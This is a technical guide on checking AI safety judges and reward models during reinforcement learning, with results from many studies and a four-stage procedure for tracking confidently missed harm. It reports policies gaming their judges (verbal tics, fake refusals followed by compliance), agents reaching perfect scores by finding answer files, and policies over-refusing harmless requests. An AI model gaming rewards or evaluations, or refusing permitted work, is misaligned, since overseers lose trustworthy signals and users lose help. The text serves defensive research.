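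In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, one model argues that a response deserves a high score, another argues against it, and a weaker judge decides after reading both. Training rewards each model for winning, which encourages the critic to find flaws that the judge would miss alone. For C, the critic only has to point out that the promised warning is missing.

With debate, each score requires several long pieces of text instead of one. The debaters can also learn to exploit the final judge, for example by inventing a plausible fault in a good response. There is little direct evidence on whether debate limits exploitation over a long training run, so it is hard to recommend over methods that use less compute.

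### Updating the judge

A judge trained on the starting policy's responses has to score very different ones later in training. Retraining the judge on the latest responses directly addresses this, and Wolf and colleagues' experiment is a good test because the gold model labelled new responses in every round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method they tested.

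The best results came from restarting the policy from the initial model in each round. A policy that continued from the previous round kept the flaws it had learned and produced less varied outputs, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Retraining the judge therefore means paying for new labels and discarding the policy's earlier training.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, had less success with retraining. Their policy, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote replies for clinical counselling. After one run, they identified 20 behaviours that the reward model seemed to reward too much. They built about 15,000 pairs in which the better response showed none of these behaviours, and added them to the original 30,000 or so. The retrained reward model was about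 as accurate as the old one (78.6% against 78.5%). The new policy's score on MindEval, a counselling benchmark, still rose and then fell while its reward kept rising, and most of the exploits were new.

The two results are compatible. Wolf and colleagues collected new gold judgments four times, whereas Baldo and colleagues corrected a fixed list of errors once. Baldo and colleagues also required preferred responses to score well under the old reward model, so the new pairs could pass on any of that model's errors that were not on the list.

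Baldo and colleagues mainly propose keeping the reward model and adding penalties during training. Every five steps, a large model reads 32 recent responses and their scores, and may write one new penalty for a behaviour that the reward model appears to reward. A smaller model checks every response against the current list of penalties, and each match lowers the response's score by 0.5. The table compares this method with training on the reward model alone for 200 steps. The writing scores come from EQ-Bench, a creative-writing benchmark.

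| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Writing, best | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With added penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic". The same model wrote the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method. With Kimi-K3 as the grader, the final scores were still 4.06 and 3.54. Both scores with penalties fell slightly from their peaks. The method can penalise only behaviour that has already appeared, and it needs an extra judge call for every response.

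In *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model examines recent responses every five steps and can propose changes to the rubric, to how the judge turns it into scores, or to how the program combines the scores. The program tries each proposal on saved responses and keeps the current version if none is better. On a role-playing benchmark, this method raised a 4B Qwen policy's average score across three judges from 60.9 to 65.7, while training with a fixed rubric lowered it to 59.9.

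They also started a new run with the final judge from that run and left it unchanged throughout. The policy scored only 60.6, slightly below its untrained score. A judge adapted to the late policy evidently did not suit the whole run, so developers should not expect a judge repaired during one run to work unchanged in another. Restricting the revisions to the rubric's criteria gave 61.2. The differences were much smaller on a writing benchmark, where the full method scored 57.0 and using the final judge from the start gave 56.3.

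### Stopping on a gold label

Early stopping needs no change to the reward. The developer measures a gold label on held-out prompts at regular intervals and keeps a checkpoint of the policy saved before the label began to fall. In Baldo and colleagues' runs with the reward model alone, this would have prevented a loss of 0.32 points in counselling and 4.1 in writing. It would not have reached the final scores of the runs with penalties, because the policy learns nothing more once training stops.

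Training does not have to stop at exactly the right time. If the gold score follows Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, stopping at half the KL divergence where the score peaks keeps 95% of the maximum gain, and stopping at twice that divergence keeps 92%. The main cost is labeling. With a pass rate near 80% and 500 independent labels per checkpoint, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a two-point fall could easily be chance. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint usually reduces this error.

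Early stopping fails when the gold label can be exploited in the same way as the judge. Liu and colleagues' best-scoring policy learned to refuse harmless requests while its gold ratings kept rising, so early stopping would have kept one of the worst versions. A person reading a few dozen responses would have noticed the refusals. In Wang's arithmetic experiments, the gold label was reliable, but for several pairs of policy and judge, the untrained policy was the best one to keep.

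## Checking a safety judge before, during and after training

Developers usually validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people on a fixed set of labelled responses, but training depends on how the judge scores responses the policy has not yet written. In the EvoRS study, Li and colleagues saw the scores of later responses fall into a narrow range, so a judge that separated the starting policy's responses well gave less signal as training went on. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four established safety judges did only slightly better than chance on a hard test set of responses to adversarial prompts, where another judge had flagged every response as harmful.

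Tuning a judge on a small test set also inflates its measured accuracy on that set. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated software repositories from 1 to 5. After its prompt was tuned on 15 repositories, the judge matched the reference rating exactly on 80% of those 15 but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54, which implies about 16 matches among the other 39, or 41%. Humans rated only the 15, and a model tuned to imitate their ratings rated the rest, so wrong reference ratings may explain part of the drop. Even without tuning, 15 cases would be too few, because 12 matches out of 15 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to 93%.

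Wahi recommends setting aside cases that nobody tunes on and recording only the overall score on them. Another of Wahi's safeguards is the *canary*, a case that no honest system can pass. In one set of 47 contract-review cases, agents scored 100% because they had found files containing the answers, and without those files the score was 68.1%. A faulty case exposed the agents because its reference answer called a full stop a fatal violation, a conclusion no honest analysis would have reached.

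### Accuracy and the direction of errors

*Accuracy* is the share of responses that the judge labels correctly. If 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, a judge that passes everything is 90% accurate but useless for safety training. It is better to separately report the false-pass rate among harmful responses and the false-rejection rate among harmless ones.

In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on audio-language models, people checked a judge's verdicts on 500 responses and disagreed with 46, so the judge's accuracy was 90.8%. In 43 of the 46 errors, the judge wrongly rejected a response in which the model had clearly refused and then explained the danger or suggested a legitimate alternative. A policy trained against that judge would probably learn to refuse without explaining anything.

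The earlier correction for known error rates also works on a measured pass rate. If the judge passes a share $\hat p$ of responses, the estimated share of good ones is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-},$$

where $\rho^+$ is the false-pass rate and $\rho^-$ the false-rejection rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives this formula in an equivalent form, with a confidence interval that allows for errors in the two rates. With the earlier rates of 20% and 10%, a pass rate of 76% means that 80% of the responses are good.

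Here too, the correction fails if training changes the error rates. If an exploit raises the false-pass rate to 50% and 60% of responses are good, the judge passes 74% of them, and the formula with the old rates gives an estimate of 77% good. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that its own diagnostics would not detect such a mismatch between the labelled responses and the new ones. The labelled responses therefore have to come from the current policy.

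### Calibration

A judge is *calibrated* if it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\, \lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of verdicts in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a judge gives 900 verdicts with 98% confidence, of which 873 are right (97%), and 100 verdicts with 60% confidence, of which 70 are right. The error is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.10 = 0.019$, which is low. Yet the judge was confidently wrong 27 times, and if those 27 responses have something in common, a policy can learn it.

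For this reason, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) also reports the overconfident error rate, the share of all responses that a judge gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers in its tests, but their confidence was less reliable than some others'.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a safety judge for images and text that reasons before giving its verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1. With false rejections limited to 1%, the judge caught only about a tenth of the harm it caught without that limit, because there were no intermediate scores at which to set a threshold. Used as a reward, such scores differ little from a yes-or-no verdict.

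### Repeatability

A repeatable judge gives the same response the same verdict every time. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable token at each step, does not guarantee this. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on 50 pairs of responses at temperature zero. All ten runs gave the same verdict on 80% of the pairs. On the other pairs, two runs disagreed about a third of the time.

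A stable total score can hide changes in individual outcomes. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reports that when a GPT-4.1 evaluation was repeated on 500 prompts, the total moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. A one-point change in the total is harmless when comparing two finished models, but during training each verdict affects an update, so changes in individual outcomes add noise.

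Taking the majority vote of repeated runs makes a judge's verdict more consistent, but the improvement is slow for borderline responses. Suppose a judge calls a response harmful on 40% of runs. The majority of three runs is "safe" 65% of the time, and the majority of eleven is "safe" 75% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that, on average over 29 tasks, eleven runs recovered the majority verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability.

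A judge can also be repeatable and wrong. One that always prefers the first of two responses would get a perfect repeatability score. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found real judges that had self-agreement above 0.95 but also a severe preference for one position.

### What benchmarks predict

Public benchmarks can narrow the choice of judge. RewardBench, the first widely used one for reward models, tests whether a judge scores the better of two responses higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the task harder. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the judge must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The prompts cover factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers.

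The best reward model in the benchmark comparison scored 84.1 overall and 96.7 on safety. Each safety item contains one response that declines the request and three that comply, so a judge that always preferred refusals would score very well. A high safety score is therefore no evidence that a judge accepts harmless answers.

Malik and colleagues tested how well the scores predict later results. Across 113 reward models, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling. They also trained policies with PPO on 17 of the models. Low scores roughly predicted poor results, but policies trained with judges scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 were about equally good. Results dropped sharply when the judge and the policy came from different starting models, even if the judge scored highly. These tests measured general abilities such as mathematics and coding, so they are weak evidence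 about safety training.

Other studies have also found that benchmark accuracy is a weak guide to policy performance. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists newer benchmarks for particular uses, such as long documents and individual users' preferences. On one of these, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the ranking of judges had a correlation of 0.37 with the ranking of the policies they were used to train with PPO, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 on two older benchmarks of the same kind.

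*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that two judges with nearly the same accuracy can produce very different policies. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. Each was then used to train the same eight-billion-parameter policy, and reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's performance on other tests improved with Qwen3-14B as the judge but collapsed with RRM-32B.

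The judges' written reasons offered an explanation. When someone's presentation has gone badly, a judge may correctly prefer a comforting reply, but only because it has bullet points. Lai and colleagues counted how often a correct choice came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation. On the three benchmarks, the rates were 59%, 37% and 62% for RRM-32B and 40%, 20% and 37% for Qwen3-14B. Counting only correct choices with matching reasons raised the correlation with training results from 0.22–0.38 to 0.92–0.96. The increase is large, but it comes from a handful of judges, including some that Lai and colleagues had trained for good reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and checked whether the judges' reasons matched them.

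Accuracy is a limited measure of a judge partly because it counts every error as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified policy that some errors do no harm and a few speed up learning. Suppose a response with a full safety warning deserves a score of 1, one with a vague warning 0.7 and one with no warning 0, and the policy writes vague warnings much more often than full ones. With correct scores, the policy may settle on vague warnings for a long time. A judge that wrongly gives vague warnings 0 prevents this. Measures that account for the harm of each error usually predicted training results better than accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly. Shang and colleagues stress that a judge's usefulness also depends on the starting policy and the learning algorithm, which a score on a fixed test set leaves out.

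When choosing a judge, a short pilot run is more useful than another point on a leaderboard. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an eight-billion-parameter judge with strong test accuracy gave nearly identical scores to the responses within every group inspected late in training. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters kept more spread in its rewards and trained a better policy.

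### Freezing the question and the threshold

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) turned checks of this kind into a four-stage procedure for safety judges. The procedure was applied mainly to Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability instead of text. One of the questions Jev answers is whether a response meaningfully helps to cause harm. If Jev's probability of harm is $p$, its confidence is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$.

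The program trusts a verdict if its confidence reaches a threshold, set here at 0.93. A response with a 4% probability of harm passes without further checks because confidence is 96%. For a response with a 30% probability of harm, confidence is only 70%, so the verdict is uncertain and the program can refer the response to a stronger judge. Referral never catches a *confident miss*, which is a harmful response that passes with high confidence.

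Before training, the developer chooses the wording of the questions and the threshold, then freezes both. Lee and colleagues chose the lowest threshold at which Jev's confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled responses, and they left those responses out of later tests.

Small changes in wording are enough to justify the freeze. According to *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), rewriting a safety policy without changing its meaning flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the judge's normal variation. The order of the output belongs in the freeze too. Wahi's judge matched the reference ratings 42.6% of the time when it gave the score first and 51.9% when it gave reasons first, with the same rubric. (For the small judges in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, putting the verdict first worked better, so developers have to test the order for each judge.)

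### Testing the direction of errors offline

In the second stage, the judge scores existing responses that humans have already labeled. Lee and colleagues used 1,609 responses from WildGuardTest, 267 of them harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of the harmful responses (11.2%) and confidently rejected none of the harmless ones. All its confident errors were therefore of the kind that a policy can exploit.

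Jev was also the best calibrated of the three judges, with an expected calibration error of 0.014, against 0.049 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.056 for WildGuard, but it did not have fewer confident misses. With thresholds set so that each judge referred the same share of responses, Llama Guard 3 missed 10.9% of the harmful responses and WildGuard missed 12.4%. Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev missed. If their errors were independent, we would expect about three shared misses, so combining these judges would help less than their separate error rates suggest.

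Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut Jev's confident misses to 1.9% of the harmful responses, but 63% of all responses then needed referral. Lee and colleagues also added sentences to 801 harmful responses claiming, for example, that the content was safe. This crude exploit changed at most 1.7% of the verdicts and none of the confident ones, but the 30 misses show that the judge has subtler weaknesses.

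These results are more useful when broken down by type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges recognized explicit violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. An average over both could hide a serious weakness in recognizing unsafe advice.

### Tracking share and amount during training

The third stage is a training run with the judge's score as the reward. Two *reference judges*, which have no influence on the reward, label the responses for comparison. Lee and colleagues used Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, and tracked two quantities on harmful prompts:

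$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{confident misses}}{\text{harmful responses}}, \qquad \text{amount} = \frac{\text{confident misses}}{\text{all responses}}.$$

They call the first the gate-pass rate and the second the passed-harm rate. The two rates can move in opposite directions, as happened in one run on Llama. The table scales that run's percentages to 10,000 responses in each period.

| | First 50 steps | Steps 150–299 |
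|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 1,030 | 300 |
| Confident misses | 148 | 54 |
| Other harmful responses | 882 | 246 |
| Share | 14.3% | 18.1% |
| Amount | 1.48% | 0.54% |

The share of the remaining harm that the judge missed rose because training removed 72% of the harm it could detect and 64% of the harm it couldn't. Someone who tracked only this share would have concluded that the policy was learning to evade the judge, even though both kinds of harm had fallen.

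The judge passes this stage if the 95% interval for the change lies entirely below zero. If it lies entirely above zero, the policy is shifting toward harm that the judge misses, and the developer needs another judge or another form of reward. People have to examine the responses if the interval includes zero or if the second reference judge finds a significant rise. The interval comes from resampling whole prompts, since the eight responses to one prompt are not independent.

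### Which rewards passed

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps with GRPO. The standard reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm on harmful prompts, and one minus its probability of a refusal on other prompts. Some runs added a helpfulness score on the other prompts.

According to Qwen3Guard, the amount of confidently passed harm fell in all 11 runs with these probability rewards. The fall was significant in seven runs, and the other four needed a human audit. According to gpt-oss-120b, the amount fell in ten of the 11 runs. The table shows results for Llama, with a slash separating the two main runs of each kind.

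| Reward on harmful prompts | Amount, early → late | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 28.7% | 28.7% | – |
| Probability | 1.48% → 0.54% / 1.74% → 1.30% | 4.0% / 15.3% | 25.6% / 15.7% | 22.7% / 34.1% |
| Probability, plus helpfulness elsewhere | 1.25% → 0.47% / 1.43% → 0.47% | 1.7% / 3.3% | 42.8% / 22.9% | 59.4% / 53.2% |
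| Yes or no | 2.41% → 3.93% / 2.00% → 3.74% | 16.3% / 16.7% | 9.0% / 24.0% | 27.5% / 33.9% |
| Probability, with referral | 1.58% → 2.59% / 1.65% → 2.27% | 2.3% / 9.7% | 49.7% / 39.3% | 17.0% / 26.2% |

The third column uses HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and the fourth uses OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. With the helpfulness term, the share of HarmBench requests that the policy fulfilled fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3% by the end of training, and the policy beat the original model in general helpfulness. The decline was not steady, so a single checkpoint is weak evidence. In one of these runs, the policy fulfilled 5.7% of the harmful requests at step 100, 11.0% at step 200 and 1.7% at step 300.

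The yes-or-no reward failed. It used the same judge but gave 1 if the probability of harm was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Harmful responses that the judge confidently passed became significantly more common in both runs. HarmBench attack success fell, so someone checking only that benchmark would have thought the reward worked. One reason for the failure may be that all eight rewards were equal in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, compared with 70–75% when the reward was based on the probability itself. The probability can also separate two responses that both pass. If a harmful response has a 5% probability of harm and a refusal has 0.1%, the refusal still gets the higher reward, and GRPO enlarges the difference when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Lee and colleagues ran this test only on Llama.

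They later split the prompts by subject. The amount rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points on medical and mental-health prompts, which made up about a tenth of the harmful prompts, and by 1.1 and 1.2 points on the rest. Only the rises on the health prompts were significant, and only when measured with Qwen3Guard. They are still a good reason to track the amount by category.

Sending uncertain responses to a stronger judge, GPT-4o mini, for yes-or-no verdicts did not clearly improve safety. HarmBench results varied too much to show a benefit, and refusals of harmless requests rose in both runs.

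The reference judges disagreed about the runs that used WildGuard's probability as the reward. Qwen3Guard found no change in the share of unsafe responses, but gpt-oss-120b found a rise in both runs, which was significant in one (from 0.95% to 2.01%). Most of the responses behind the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so the researchers would have missed the rise if they had used it alone.

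### What the human audit found

In the fourth stage, people read responses from the end of training. Most of these should be responses that the judge confidently passed but a reference judge flagged, with some that both passed. Lee and colleagues had two annotators label 200 responses from two Llama runs trained with the probability reward.

Of the 60 responses that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard flagged, 13.3% were harmful according to the final human labels, with an interval from 5.0% to 23.3%. Relying on Qwen3Guard as the reference judge therefore greatly overestimated the number of confident misses. Its estimate of the trend may still be right, but the audit covered only the last 50 steps, which is not enough to confirm it.

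Across the whole audit, people found ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o mini caught none of them. Two much stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both caught the same one and missed the other nine. Sending every response to a stronger judge might therefore still have missed responses like these.

However, the annotators often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa was only 0.21, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, and they did not agree that any of the ten responses was harmful. Some of the "misses" may be cases where reasonable people differ about what counts as harm. Before a larger audit, the developer should write clearer guidelines and have a third person settle disagreements.

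The size of an audit limits which rates of harm it can rule out. If people read 300 randomly chosen responses that the judge passed and find none harmful, the true rate of harmful responses among those passed could still be about 1%, since the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly $3/n$ for $n$ responses.

There are other reasons for caution. The policies had only seven or eight billion parameters, each main setup had two runs, and training changed only a small add-on to each model. Only two judges served as rewards. Two of the four runs that needed an audit did not get one. Both reference judges may share Jev's blind spot, in which case measured harm could fall while real harm did not. Before the experiments, Lee and colleagues had fixed only the rule for choosing the threshold. They drew the other criteria from the same experiments, so those criteria need testing on new runs.

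### Checking for needless refusals

A policy that refuses everything would pass the safety tests above, so evaluators usually also test for over-refusal with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the helpfulness term did not prevent over-refusal. The Qwen policy refused 17.9% of OR-Bench-Hard requests before training. After the two runs that used the term, it refused 70.2% and 26.6%.

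*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that training a model to refuse a harmful prompt also raises its probability of refusing prompts it represents similarly. In the paper's fine-tuning experiments, models came to refuse more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded toxic. One small model's probability of refusing an ordinary prompt reached about 10% partway through training.

*UpSafe°C* (2025) compares its safety method with ordinary fine-tuning on OR-Bench-Hard, and the result depends on how one counts partial refusals. Full refusals were 30.1% with the method and 39.9% with fine-tuning, but adding partial refusals brings the totals to 39.8% and 40.9%. Some partial refusals may still help the user, so people should read a sample before treating them as success or failure.

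Refusal rates also need a breakdown by category, because refusals can increase for one kind of question without changing the overall rate, as in Yue and Vance's experiment. Suppose a test has 20 categories of 50 harmless prompts, and the policy refuses two in each, or 4% overall. After training, it refuses one in each of 19 categories and 21 of the 50 about medication. The overall rate is still 4%, but the rate for medication has risen to 42%. Fifty prompts per category are enough to detect a change that large but too few to detect a small one, since a rate of 10% has a standard error of about four percentage points.

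The refusal detector also needs validation. On the refusal questions where Jev was uncertain, GPT-4o mini was right only 27% to 37% of the time, so Lee and colleagues did not use it for that part of the reward.

### When the judge's version changes

A provider can replace a judge in the middle of a project, and the new version may score the same responses differently. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an upgrade shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale, and one version became unavailable during the study. Checking only the replacement's accuracy is not enough. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tests judges that include four successive MiniMax releases. Besides accuracy, it measures whether verdicts depend on the order or length of the responses and whether different judges make the same errors.

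To detect such changes, developers can keep a fixed set of responses and rescore it at regular intervals. If those scores move, the judge has changed. If they stay the same while scores for new responses fall, the policy has probably changed. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, rescoring 20 essays detected four of the five shifts. A change to the scoring prompt can also shift the judge's scores. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates this by telling the same model to grade more strictly.

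*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends recalibrating only if all scores have moved up or down together. If the new judge ranks the responses in a different order, the old responses need new scores, and if it can no longer tell them apart, it should not be used. A uniform shift has little effect on training with group comparisons, because subtracting the group mean removes it, but it does put any threshold or cap in the wrong place.

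Lee and colleagues scored all 4,324 offline responses again with a new version of Jev, for $0.14. The two versions agreed on at least 98.2% of the responses in each dataset, and the new version had 29 confident misses, compared with 30 for the old one. The old threshold still met the accuracy rule, so they kept it. Choosing a new threshold would have lowered it to 0.86 because of one or two responses. They recommend repeating the offline tests and a training run after an update, and choosing a new threshold only if the old one fails the rule. A different judge has to go through all four stages.

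### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's score rises but human labels do not improve | The policy is exploiting the judge | Read the highest-scoring responses |
| The amount of confidently passed harm rises | Harm is moving into the blind spot | Audit confident passes, then try another judge or form of reward |
| The share rises but the amount falls | Training is removing visible harm faster than missed harm | Check the amount with a second reference judge |
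| The reference judges disagree about the trend | One of them has a blind spot | Have people label the responses that only one judge flags |
| Most groups have equal scores | The judge no longer separates the policy's responses | Compare a finer score with human labels on new responses |
| Refusals rise in one category | The judge rejects good answers there | Measure false rejections in that category |
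| Scores for the fixed responses change | The judge or its prompt has changed | Repeat the offline tests |
| A system passes a canary case | The answers have leaked | Search its files and prompts for them |
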